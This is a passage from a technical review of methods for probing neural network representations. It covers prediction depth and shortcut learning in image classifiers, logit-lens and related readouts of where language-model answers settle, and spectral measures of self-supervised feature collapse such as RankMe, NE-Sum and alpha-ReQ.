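Most clean images contribute less than $\delta$ at layer $K$. The others contribute at most $M$, the largest possible gain, and each later layer adds at most $\epsilon$. This gives an upper limit for the clean data:

$$I_{\text{clean}} \le (1-\psi)\delta + \psi M + (N-K)\epsilon.$$

The conclusion follows only if $(K-L)\tau \ge \psi M + (N-K)\epsilon$, which the stated assumptions do not guarantee. This condition is harder to meet when the shortcut is very easy. Suppose two classes are equally common, so $M$ is 1 bit, and $\psi$ is 0.1. If a k-NN probe already has 0.95 bits at layer $L$, later layers can add at most 0.05 bits, less than the 0.1 bits needed to cover $\psi M$ alone. The proposition may still be true in such cases, since information is already high at layer $L$, but this proof does not establish it. The lower limit also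 counts unsettled shortcut images as contributing at least zero, although their gains can be negative.

The measurements support the link better than the proof does. In the table, remaining uncertainty is the average loss of a predictor that has seen the image. Both datasets in each pair have the same mix of labels, so less remaining uncertainty means more V-information.

| Dataset | Mean prediction depth | Remaining uncertainty |
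|---|---|---|
| NIH, sick patients with drains | 53.43 | 0.1171 |
| NIH, sick patients without drains | 75.33 | 0.2321 |
| KMNIST with patch | 1.06 | 0.0024 |
| KMNIST without patch | 5.25 | 0.0585 |

The KMNIST pair isolates the effect of the patch, but the NIH pair isolates the effect of the drains less clearly, because patients with drains may differ from the others in ways that also make their X-rays easier to classify.

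Even if the link were perfect, V-information would not be a test for shortcuts, because a shortcut that is reliable in the data raises it just as a core feature would. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports a similar problem with mutual information. In a dataset of films, some features of appearance and setting had higher mutual information with the genre labels than several features that were mostly core.

### Predictivity and availability

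*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

They tested the two separately with artificial data containing a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by increasing its size in the input, or made the core feature less available by passing it through more layers of a random nonlinear network. They then compared each trained network with a statistically optimal classifier, because some reliance on a correlated shortcut can be optimal. The difference in reliance is the network's *shortcut bias*.

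When the shortcut was sufficiently more available than the core feature, networks relied more on the shortcut, even though it was less predictive. In one example, the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and was 64 times as large as the core feature in the input. With these settings, deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut. Linear networks had little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

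The paper's theory approximates a very wide network by a measure of similarity between inputs. For a linear network, this measure simply adds up the contributions of the features. For a network that replaces negative values with zero, the approximation includes the square of that sum, which gives larger features disproportionate weight. If feature $i$ has size $a_i$ and $\mu_i$ rises with its predictivity, the nonlinear network favours the more available feature when

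$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2) > 0.$$

For predictivities of 90% and 85%, $\mu$ is 1.28 and 1.04, so the weaker feature needs to be only about 1.24 times as large to be favoured. The formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, so the effect of greater depth is an experimental finding.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks are not immune to shortcuts either. The theory of Hermann and colleagues assumes that examples of a class vary little. Lim and colleagues consider groups of examples with more variation, where the groups' average positions are at right angles to one another. The weight that a linear network gives to a group's direction then has the size

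$$|w| = \frac{\pi m}{S + \pi m^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the data, $m$ is the length of its average vector and $S$ is the average variance within groups. With $m = S = 1$, a group with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If $S$ is close to zero, both get a weight close to 1. A shortcut shared by most of the training images can therefore dominate even a linear network.

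Hermann and colleagues also found the bias in images. A ResNet-18 that could use the colour of either a circle or a square relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, making the birds larger, removing parts of the background or turning it grey improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

Availability helps explain why prediction depth responds to shortcuts. A feature that takes up much of the input strongly affects the distances between images, so a k-NN probe can group images by it in an early layer. Neither low prediction depth nor high availability shows whether the feature will still predict the label on other data.

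### Telling a typical example from a shortcut

An early answer may mean that the image is typical of its class, so Murali and colleagues first ask whether the task should be easy. Many early answers are normal for handwritten digits but suspicious for a disease that radiologists find hard to see. This check requires knowing what makes a task hard for a network, which people can misjudge.

Heatmaps can then highlight a possible shortcut, such as a chest drain, but they do not show that the final answer depends on it. Stronger evidence comes from changing the suspected shortcut while leaving the core feature alone, as in the tests with blanked pictures and swapped backgrounds. If accuracy does not fall, the early answers probably do not rely on that shortcut.

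For medical images, such changes require realistic editing. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of a chosen disease to X-rays that had no abnormal findings. In all the models tested, adding one disease changed the predicted probabilities of others, which the paper interprets as likely shortcut learning. This interpretation depends on the edits adding only signs of the chosen disease, since any other traces they leave could also change the predictions.

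These tests require a suspected shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for one by collecting images from different classes that receive the same prediction and extracting what their representations share. For example, landbirds that a network classifies as waterbirds might share a water background with real waterbirds. The method needs class labels but no labels for the shortcut. It also needs some images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and there are no such images in a dataset where the shortcut always predicts the correct class.

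Comparing mean depths before and after further training requires the same kind of evidence. If depths fall and accuracy holds on images where the suspected shortcut does not work, the network may be separating the classes in earlier layers. If accuracy falls on those images, the lower depths may instead reflect greater reliance on the shortcut.

### Shortcuts that appear late

Recent theory supports the idea that networks learn easy shortcuts first, at least in an extreme case. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study data in which the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign (the core feature), while a third coordinate (the shortcut) matches the label in nearly every example. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the core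 feature. Accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of exceptions to the shortcut to approach zero as the number of coordinates grows. When that share is fixed, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network can eventually learn the core feature too.

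With other features, networks may not learn the shortcut first. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on artificial features made of simpler parts that build on one another. The networks learned the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, and methods that assume the shortcut is learned first could fail completely. An early peak here could contain answers based on either feature.

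Some shortcuts may also not appear in the early layers. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, planted shortcuts in medical images and measured the confidence of linear probes at different layers. Noise spread across the whole image affected confidence in early layers, while a small local mark affected it only in later layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, also found that shortcut learning is spread throughout a network.

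In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) applied the linear-probe method to chest drains in the NIH images. They attached 17 probes to the frozen image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text. Confidence stayed low and similar for all patient groups through the first 13 blocks and diverged only after that. Murali and colleagues, by contrast, found early peaks on the same collection.

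The probes may account for part of the difference. Boland's and Pedersen's probes average each feature over the whole image before classifying it, which can dilute a small mark and discards its position. The k-NN probes of Murali and colleagues keep a coarse grid of positions. Murali and colleagues also trained their network to detect pneumothorax, while Pedersen and colleagues left the MedCLIP encoder unchanged. The early peaks may also come more from other marks than from drains. When Murali and colleagues trained a very small convolutional network to recognise drains, its AUROC was only 0.58, so a drain is not an especially simple feature.

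Pedersen and colleagues also found a much smaller gap in accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This is weak evidence that the model ignores drains, because they divided both the sick and the healthy patients by drain, and a drain cannot help separate sick from healthy in a group where everyone has one. The drain labels are also unreliable. Another network had labelled drains in the images without pneumothorax, and it marked nearly half of those in the test set as showing one. Of five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected, three were labelled as having no drain but contained one.

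None of these later studies computed prediction depth with k-NN probes, so they do not directly test Murali and colleagues' method. They do suggest that a shortcut may be present even without an early peak. A direct test would plant shortcuts of different sizes and strengths in the same images, include clean datasets of varying difficulty, and count missed shortcuts and false alarms.

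## Where a language model's answer settles depends on how it is read

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary before choosing each one. As with an image classifier, we can measure the layer from which its answer stays the same, but the result depends heavily on the method used to read the layers. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same two models and the same text. The answer settled, on average, after about a fifth of the layers by one method, but only in the last tenth or so by two others.

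### Decoding every layer

Most language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to a running list of numbers, the *state*, at every position in the text. If $h_\ell$ is the state that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ computes the update, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the state and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token. The results, called logits, determine the probabilities.

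In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied this final step to the intermediate states of GPT-2. The method is known as the *logit lens*:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens needs no k-NN probes or stored training examples. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it amounts to setting the updates from all later layers to zero. In GPT-2, the readings typically went from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind and then to better guesses, often coming close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

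*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) applies the rule for prediction depth to the most probable token at each layer and calls the result the *settling layer*. Dividing this layer's number by the last layer's number gives a *settling depth* between 0 and 1. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) instead finds the layer after which the model's final choice of token stays among the top few candidates. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares all the probabilities at each layer with the final ones and takes the first layer where they are close enough, even if they move away again later.

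### When the output matrix misreads a state

The logit lens assumes that an intermediate state represents candidate tokens along the same directions as the final state, which need not be true. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the state at every layer. The lens would fail on such a model even though the rotations lose no information.

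Suppose a state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" with the row (1, 0) and "dog" with the row (0, 1). The final state (3, 1) gives "cat" a logit of 3 and "dog" a logit of 1. If a middle layer holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 3), the logit lens gives "dog" there. The answer then seems to settle only when a later layer rotates the state back.

Real models show similar problems. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their *tuned lens* corrects for this by fitting a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, so that reading $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ gives probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the first visible sign of a computation appeared six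 layers earlier with a tuned lens than with the logit lens in the same model.

But a tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may produce an answer that the model has not yet computed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the lens can hide intermediate steps and produce readings that resemble the final output.

The *Jacobian lens* instead uses a matrix $J_\ell$ that describes how small changes to a state at layer $\ell$ change the final states, averaged over many texts and positions. It computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$. Because the average includes effects on later positions, Barez and colleagues describe the lens as a tool more for studying how a state influences the model's outputs than for predicting the next token. A poor match with the next token therefore doesn't always mean the lens has failed.

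### One set of predictions, five readouts

Gu and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, and OLMo3-7B, which has 32, at 8,128 positions in Wikipedia text. Their method, LexFrame, sends a state through the model's remaining layers but limits *attention*, the part of a transformer layer that gathers information from earlier positions. LexFrame[0] replaces the attention output with a typical value, which a linear formula estimates from the state. LexFrame[1] lets the state attend to earlier positions in every remaining layer, but those positions no longer exchange information among themselves. LexFrame[2] allows them one round of exchange.

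The table gives the average share of layers, counted back from the last, over which each method's top token matches the model's.

| Readout | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| LexFrame[0] | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| LexFrame[1] | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LexFrame[2] | 0.89 | 0.90 |

LexFrame uses computation from later layers. With no limit on the rounds of attention, it would be the same as the model, and every answer would be settled from the start. Gu and colleagues say LexFrame[1] "saves no computation". By their compute formula, using it to read every layer of OLMo3 takes about as much computation as running the whole model 33 times.

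The figure of 0.81 therefore means that, on average, from about a fifth of the way through OLMo3, the remaining layers reach the same token even without further exchange among the earlier positions. It does not mean that the model has finished its work by then. The result is still informative because the restriction does change some answers. When LexFrame[1] starts from the input, it matches the model's top token only 42% of the time in SmolLM3 and 39% in OLMo3. However, its readings were also close to the output of an OLMo3 with random weights, so close agreement alone does not show that a state contains anything learned.

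The low figures for the two lenses have a different explanation. For a given token, let $b_i$ be the unit vector along which moving the state in context $i$ raises the token's logit fastest. A lens uses one unit vector $r$ for all contexts. The average cosine between $r$ and the $b_i$ is $r \cdot \bar{b}$, where $\bar{b}$ is the average of the $b_i$. This cannot exceed the length of $\bar{b}$, which with many contexts is about $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average cosine between $b_i$ from different contexts.

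Halfway through the layers, this limit is 0.30 in SmolLM3 and 0.35 in OLMo3, while LexFrame[1] reaches 0.97 in both. The same token thus corresponds to very different directions in different texts, and no fixed direction can match them all. But the limit applies to directions, not predictions, so a lens fitted to the output could still predict the next token better than these two do. Gu and colleagues left out the tuned lens because it is trained on the same output they used for scoring, so their comparison does not measure how much of the gap the tuned lens would close.

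Their worked example is a position where OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". These are the top tokens at some of the layers:

| Layer | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | LexFrame[1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | nto | urga | Bill |
| 12 | comparison | (line breaks) | Times |
| 16 | orem | Illustrated | Guardian |
| 20 | odor | Guardian | Guardian |
| 24 | Guardian | Guardian | Guardian |

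All three methods also give "Guardian" at layers 28 and 32. Among the layers shown, the answer settles at layer 16, 20 or 24, depending on the method. The model's final probabilities are 0.29 for "Guardian" and 0.22 for "Times", so LexFrame's last change, between layers 12 and 16, is a switch between two close candidates. When settling depth is based on the top token, this switch counts the same as the logit lens's jump from "odor" to "Guardian".

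### Do harder problems take more layers?

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using short stories about families. A two-step story might state that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model then completes a sentence stating what Elizabeth is to Michael. The stories had 2 to 10 steps, and every answer was a single token, such as "daughter". The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and LLaMA families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

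Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens to see how close each state was to one from which the answer could be read directly. In every model, family words became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the largest models, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easier stories than on harder ones, but most smaller models showed no such difference.

A language model's intermediate layers can give better answers than its last layer. On 10-step stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. In those cases, a settling depth would record where the model settled on the blank. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format was part of the cause, since this model had been trained to expect a different one.

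They also used *causal patching*, which does not depend on decoding a state into words. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, then ran the altered story with a single state copied from the original. If copying the state at the last position restores the original answer, the information about that relation has already reached that position. In general, models used more layers to combine information across positions when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from these pretrained models limited. They say earlier studies found no adaptation to difficulty because those studies defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

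The evidence was clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task. In models with all weights trained, accuracy on longer stories rose in later layers. In models trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices (here only in the attention parts), the logit lens showed similar depths for all story lengths. But patching showed that models trained either way used more layers for longer stories.

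Late settling can also go with better answers, the opposite of the usual pattern in image classifiers. Chen, Peng and colleagues used logit-lens readings to measure the share of tokens in a response that settled in roughly the last 15% of layers. They tested eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Across the 32 combinations, the share's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69 and was negative in only two. Each correlation comes from just five groups of responses, so it is weak evidence about any single response. In their example, function words settled early, while results after a plus or equals sign settled late. A high share may therefore partly reflect how much of a response is calculation.

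### Can an early reading replace the rest of the network?

*Early exit* means stopping at a layer where the answer seems to have settled. Gong and colleagues noted for TabPFN-3 that deciding when to stop requires a signal that is available while the network is running. Gu and colleagues used the probability of the current top token as the signal, with a threshold meant to keep 95% agreement with the full model. With the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, the model could skip at most 4% of its layers this way.

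Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in *SimLens* for multiple-choice and yes/no questions. At a chosen layer, they keep only the first and last positions of the prompt and run these through the remaining layers. The table compares this with direct decoding at the same layer in LLaMA-7B.

| Questions | Layer | Direct decoding | Two positions continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 24 | 20.4% | 70.6% |
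| BoolQ (yes/no) | 16 | 0.0% | 84.9% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 19 | 16.9% | 43.6% |

Guessing between the two answers would get many yes/no questions right, so direct decoding must have been producing other tokens to score 0% on them, even though the state already contained enough for the upper layers to find the answer. The comparison uses the layers where the two-position method did best, which makes the gaps look larger. On three newer models tested by scoring the possible answers, the best results of the two-position method and the logit lens differed by about one percentage point at most, although the two-position method usually reached its best result several layers earlier.

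The complete system also includes a small trained monitor that determines when to drop the other positions. It ran 1.15 times as fast as the full model at its most accurate settings, and 1.40 times as fast when Ma and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by up to one point. For these short answers, an intermediate state can thus replace much of the computation on the rest of the prompt, but the last position must still pass through the upper layers. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method speeds up long text generation.

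### When further training changes the depth

Settling depth depends on both the network and the readout used to measure it. If it changes after further training, the network may be reaching its answer at a different point, or its states may have become easier or harder for that readout to decode.

Gu and colleagues show that the second effect can be large. The logit lens's agreement with the final top token, averaged over layers, fell from 21% at the first checkpoint they tested to 4% in the finished base model for SmolLM3, and from 27% to 15% for OLMo3. LexFrame[1] stayed at 85% or more at every trained checkpoint. The main change was that the intermediate states had moved away from the output directions, but an engineer using only the logit lens could conclude that answers were settling at later layers as training progressed.

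Training can also make states easier to read without improving the model. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in four blocks, each of which learned to predict the next token through a copy of the same output matrix. The early blocks' predictions matched the final block's 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% for the intermediate layers of an ordinarily trained model. Small extra networks between the blocks and the output matrix account for some of this difference. Yet the ordinary model was slightly better at predicting text, with a *perplexity* of 21.6 against 23.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

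In the family-story experiment, training all the weights made family words readable at much earlier layers, especially in larger models, but it also raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 14.2 to over 1,000. With LoRA, the words became readable at about the same depth as before, and perplexity was at most 14.5. The LoRA models also kept their accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 steps, longer than any in training, while the fully trained models did worse on them.

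A fitted lens may need to be refitted after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, as one fitted to Vicuna itself. *Silent Dissent* (2026) more cautiously refits a Jacobian lens for an instruction-tuned Gemma model and uses the base model's lens only as a secondary check. Applying both lenses to the retrained network helps to distinguish a delay in the answer from a change in the form of the states. If the answer settles later with the old lens but at the original depth with the new one, the states have probably changed form without delaying the answer.

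## Measures of the shape of a whole feature set

Prediction depth is measured by tracking the prediction for a single input through the layers of a network. Other measures use the representations of thousands of inputs at one layer, treated as a cloud with one point per input. They describe the cloud's shape, such as how many directions it extends in or whether it lies on a curved surface. None of them needs labels. Interest in them grew after researchers found that self-supervised training can fail in a way that can't be detected from its loss.

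### Dimensional collapse

Many SSL methods train a network to produce matching outputs for two altered copies of an image. A network can do this trivially by giving every image the same output. Researchers call this *complete collapse*, and every SSL method needs some way to prevent it. SimCLR, for example, pushes the outputs for different images apart.

In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a less obvious failure. They trained three versions of a network on CIFAR-10, each with a projector that outputs 128 numbers.

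| Version | Average correlation between outputs | Training loss | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching task only | 0.13 | 0.00 | 35.4% |
| Each output forced to vary | 0.99 | 7.01 | 70.9% |
| Outputs forced to vary and decorrelated | 0.00 | 39.04 | 84.4% |

With only the matching task, the outputs hardly differed between images. Forcing each of the 128 output numbers to vary fixed this, but the numbers were then so strongly correlated that together they carried little more information than one of them alone. Hua and colleagues call this *dimensional collapse*, where the points spread out along only a few of the available directions. Removing the correlations raised accuracy by another 14 points. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would have meant choosing the one with the worst features.

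SimCLR can suffer dimensional collapse even though it pushes the outputs for different images apart, as Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet and measured how much its 128-number outputs varied in each direction. In a number of directions, the outputs barely varied.

They give two explanations, both derived for linear networks. One is that the alterations to the images are too strong. In a network with a single layer of weights $W$, training changes the weights at the rate

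$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX,$$

where $X$ is a weighted covariance of the data minus a weighted covariance of the changes that the alterations make. Suppose that in some direction the images have a variance of 1 and the alterations add a variance of 1.5. Then $X$ is −0.5 in that direction, and if $X$ stays fixed, the weights shrink in proportion to $e^{-0.5t}$. The network learns to ignore the direction because it differs more between copies of one image than between images.

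The other explanation applies even when the alterations are mild. With two layers, a direction's strength in each layer grows at a rate proportional to that strength times the square of its strength in the other layer. If each direction is equally strong in both layers, one that starts out a tenth as strong as another grows at a thousandth of the rate, so the gap between weak and strong directions becomes large.

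The collapse mainly affects the layer the loss is applied to, which helps explain why a projector is useful. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projector, the 2,048-dimensional representations collapsed and a linear probe reached 51.5% on ImageNet. With the usual two-layer projector, the representations did not collapse and the probe reached 66.5%. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also places the collapse after the projector, not before it.

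Dimensional collapse harms accuracy and is visible in the features alone. This suggested comparing training runs without labels by counting the directions in which their features vary.

### RankMe and NE-Sum

The first step in counting directions is to stack the representations into a matrix with one row per image. A *singular value decomposition* then finds the direction in which the points extend furthest, then the direction of greatest extent at right angles to the first, and so on. The extent in direction $i$ is the singular value $\sigma_i$. If the features have a mean of zero, $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to their variance in that direction, $\lambda_i$, which is an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The ordered list of these values is the *spectrum*.

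The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero, but on a computer, rounding errors make nearly all of them slightly positive. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use a smoother count instead:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The sum is the entropy of the shares $p_i$, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The exponential converts this entropy into a number of directions. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each share for numerical stability.

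*NE-Sum* divides the total variance by the largest variance in any direction:

$$\text{NE-Sum} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}.$$

The table gives both measures for three small sets of centred features.

| Singular values | RankMe | NE-Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, and 1 from pure noise | 3 | 3 |

For the values 3 and 1, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.562, and its exponential is 1.75. The variances are proportional to the squares of the values, 9 and 1, which makes the weaker direction count for much less, and NE-Sum is 10/9, or 1.11. The last row shows that neither measure distinguishes a direction that helps recognise images from one that contains only random numbers.

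Published variants are easy to confuse. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses the entropy of the variances, not of the singular values, and divides it by its maximum so that the score runs from 0 to 1. The features in the first row would score 0.47. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) uses *stable rank*, which equals NE-Sum when the features have a mean of zero. Without centring, an offset shared by every image would count as a large direction.

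### Why more directions should help

The argument for RankMe starts from Cover's theorem (1965): the more dimensions a set of points spans, the more likely it is that a linear classifier can separate randomly chosen labels. For example, four points can receive two labels in 16 ways. If the points lie on a line, a single threshold can produce only 8 of these labelings. If they lie in a plane, with no three in line, a straight line can produce 14. If they span three dimensions, a flat surface can produce all 16.

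Garrido and colleagues add that a linear probe cannot make up for missing directions, because multiplying features by a matrix never increases their rank. They therefore conclude that the highest training accuracy a probe can reach rises with the rank of the features until the rank exceeds the number of classes.

This argument concerns training accuracy, and it applies to meaningless labels as much as to real ones. Garrido and colleagues extend it to test accuracy based on experiments with 110 networks from five SSL methods, in which training and test accuracy rose together. They describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. They also advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, since methods differ in more than rank.

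NE-Sum comes from *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), which treats collapse and whitening as opposite ends of a scale. Features are *whitened* when their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and NE-Sum then reaches its maximum, the number of dimensions. The paper reports that a network's position on the scale affects how well its features generalise, particularly when labels are scarce.

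### α-ReQ and the rate of decay

Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, argue that an even spread is not the ideal. They took the idea partly from recordings of the visual cortex of mice and macaques, where the variance in the $n$th direction is roughly proportional to $1/n$. Many neural networks have a similar pattern, which they describe by a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

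If the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the feature covariance matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, follow a power law $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, then a plot of $\log \lambda_i$ against $\log i$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Fitting a line to this plot gives an estimate of $\alpha$. A value of 0 means that variance is spread evenly across directions, and a high value means that a few directions dominate. Agrawal and colleagues propose that representations are best when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

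For linear regression on features with such a spectrum, they prove that the time gradient descent needs to fit $N$ training examples grows as $N^\alpha$, because gradient descent learns slowly in directions with little variance. For 1,000 examples, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 would multiply the time by about 1,000. They also prove an upper limit on the error for new examples, which is higher when $\alpha$ is low because a larger share of the variance then lies outside the leading directions.

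These results suggest that $\alpha$ should be neither very high nor very low, but they do not show that it should be 1. A higher upper limit on the error also does not mean that the actual error is higher. The value of 1 comes from the brain recordings and from an earlier theorem that, in infinitely many dimensions, a model that fits its training data perfectly generalises well only if $\alpha$ is 1. Agrawal and colleagues note that the condition may be looser in finite dimensions, although values near 1 also worked best in their simulations.

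The table compares the three spectral measures for features with 2,048 dimensions that follow the power law exactly.

| α | Variance in the ten largest directions | RankMe | NE-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 36% | about 1,590 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 94% | about 280 | 1.6 |

Features with the decay that Agrawal and colleagues recommend have more than three quarters of the maximum RankMe but an NE-Sum of only 8. When the variance is spread almost evenly across directions, RankMe changes slowly because taking square roots of the variances reduces the differences between them and because the entropy depends on every direction. NE-Sum falls quickly because it divides everything by the largest variance. In simulations over a wide range of decay rates and dimensions, Arputharaj and colleagues also found that NE-Sum was much more sensitive than RankMe near an even spread.

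A fitted slope means little if the spectrum does not follow a power law. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fit uncollapsed representations well but not collapsed projector outputs, whose spectrum has a plateau of high values followed by a drop. Arputharaj and colleagues report that many real spectra are nearly flat over most of their range and then fall sharply, so the estimate of $\alpha$ depends on which part of the curve is fitted. They therefore used the same range for every network, from the 10th eigenvalue to 90% of the way through the list.

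Estimating $\alpha$ also takes more data. Tsitsulin and colleagues compared samples of ImageNet images with the full training set and found that RankMe and NE-Sum came within 10% of their full-set values with 8,192 images, while $\alpha$ needed 32,768.

### Spread on a sphere

If we scale every representation to length 1, all the points lie on the surface of a sphere. Tsitsulin and colleagues introduced *Self-Cluster* to measure how far the points are from an even spread over that surface. The calculation takes the cosine between every pair of representations, squares it and adds up the results to give a total $Q$. For $N$ images and $d$ dimensions,

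$$\text{Self-Cluster} = \frac{Q - E}{N^2 - E}, \qquad E = N + \frac{N(N-1)}{d}.$$

$E$ is the expected total for points placed at random on the sphere. Each point has a cosine of 1 with itself, together contributing $N$, and the squared cosine of two random directions averages $1/d$. If all the points coincide, every cosine is 1 and the total is $N^2$. Self-Cluster is therefore about 0 for an even spread and 1 for complete collapse. Tsitsulin and colleagues' printed formula omits the squares, but their expected and maximum values fit only the squared version.

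Despite its name, the measure does not detect clusters as such. Suppose 50 images of cats lie at (1, 0) and 50 images of dogs lie at (0, 1). Then $Q$ is 5,000 and $E$ is 5,050, so Self-Cluster is −0.01, about the same as for randomly placed points. If the dogs lie at (−1, 0) instead, every squared cosine is 1 and Self-Cluster is 1, the value for complete collapse, even though the two classes are as far apart as they can be.

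Self-Cluster, like NE-Sum, depends only on the spectrum. Arputharaj and colleagues point out that one can compute $Q$ from a $d \times d$ matrix that sums over all the images, without comparing pairs. This makes the measure practical for large datasets, where comparing every pair would take too long. When there are many images, $Q/N^2$ is the sum of the squared shares of the spectrum, which is smallest when the features extend equally in all directions.

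*Diffusion spectral entropy* also starts from pairs of images but gives most weight to close ones. It converts the distance between two representations into a similarity,

$$G_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where the width $s$ sets which distances count as close. The next step divides each similarity by the square roots of the two images' total similarities, so that crowded regions do not dominate. The measure is the entropy of the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, after scaling them to add up to 1.

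For example, four images that are all far apart give four equal eigenvalues and an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the images form two tight pairs that are far from each other, only two eigenvalues are above zero and the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If all four coincide, the entropy is 0. With a suitable width, the exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of separate groups.

The width strongly affects the entropy. If it is very small, every image counts as isolated and the entropy is high whatever the shape of the cloud. If it is very large, all the images count as close and the entropy is near zero. Arputharaj and colleagues show that for representations of length 1 and a large enough width, the similarities depend on the same cosines as Self-Cluster. Entropy and Self-Cluster ranked their 260 networks in almost exactly opposite orders, with Spearman correlations of about −0.999,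 so in practice computing both adds almost nothing.

### Intrinsic dimension

All the spectral measures count straight directions, but features can lie on a curved surface. Points spread evenly around a circle extend equally in two directions, so RankMe and NE-Sum are both 2, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on the circle. *Intrinsic dimension* is an estimate of how many such numbers are needed to locate a point in the feature set.

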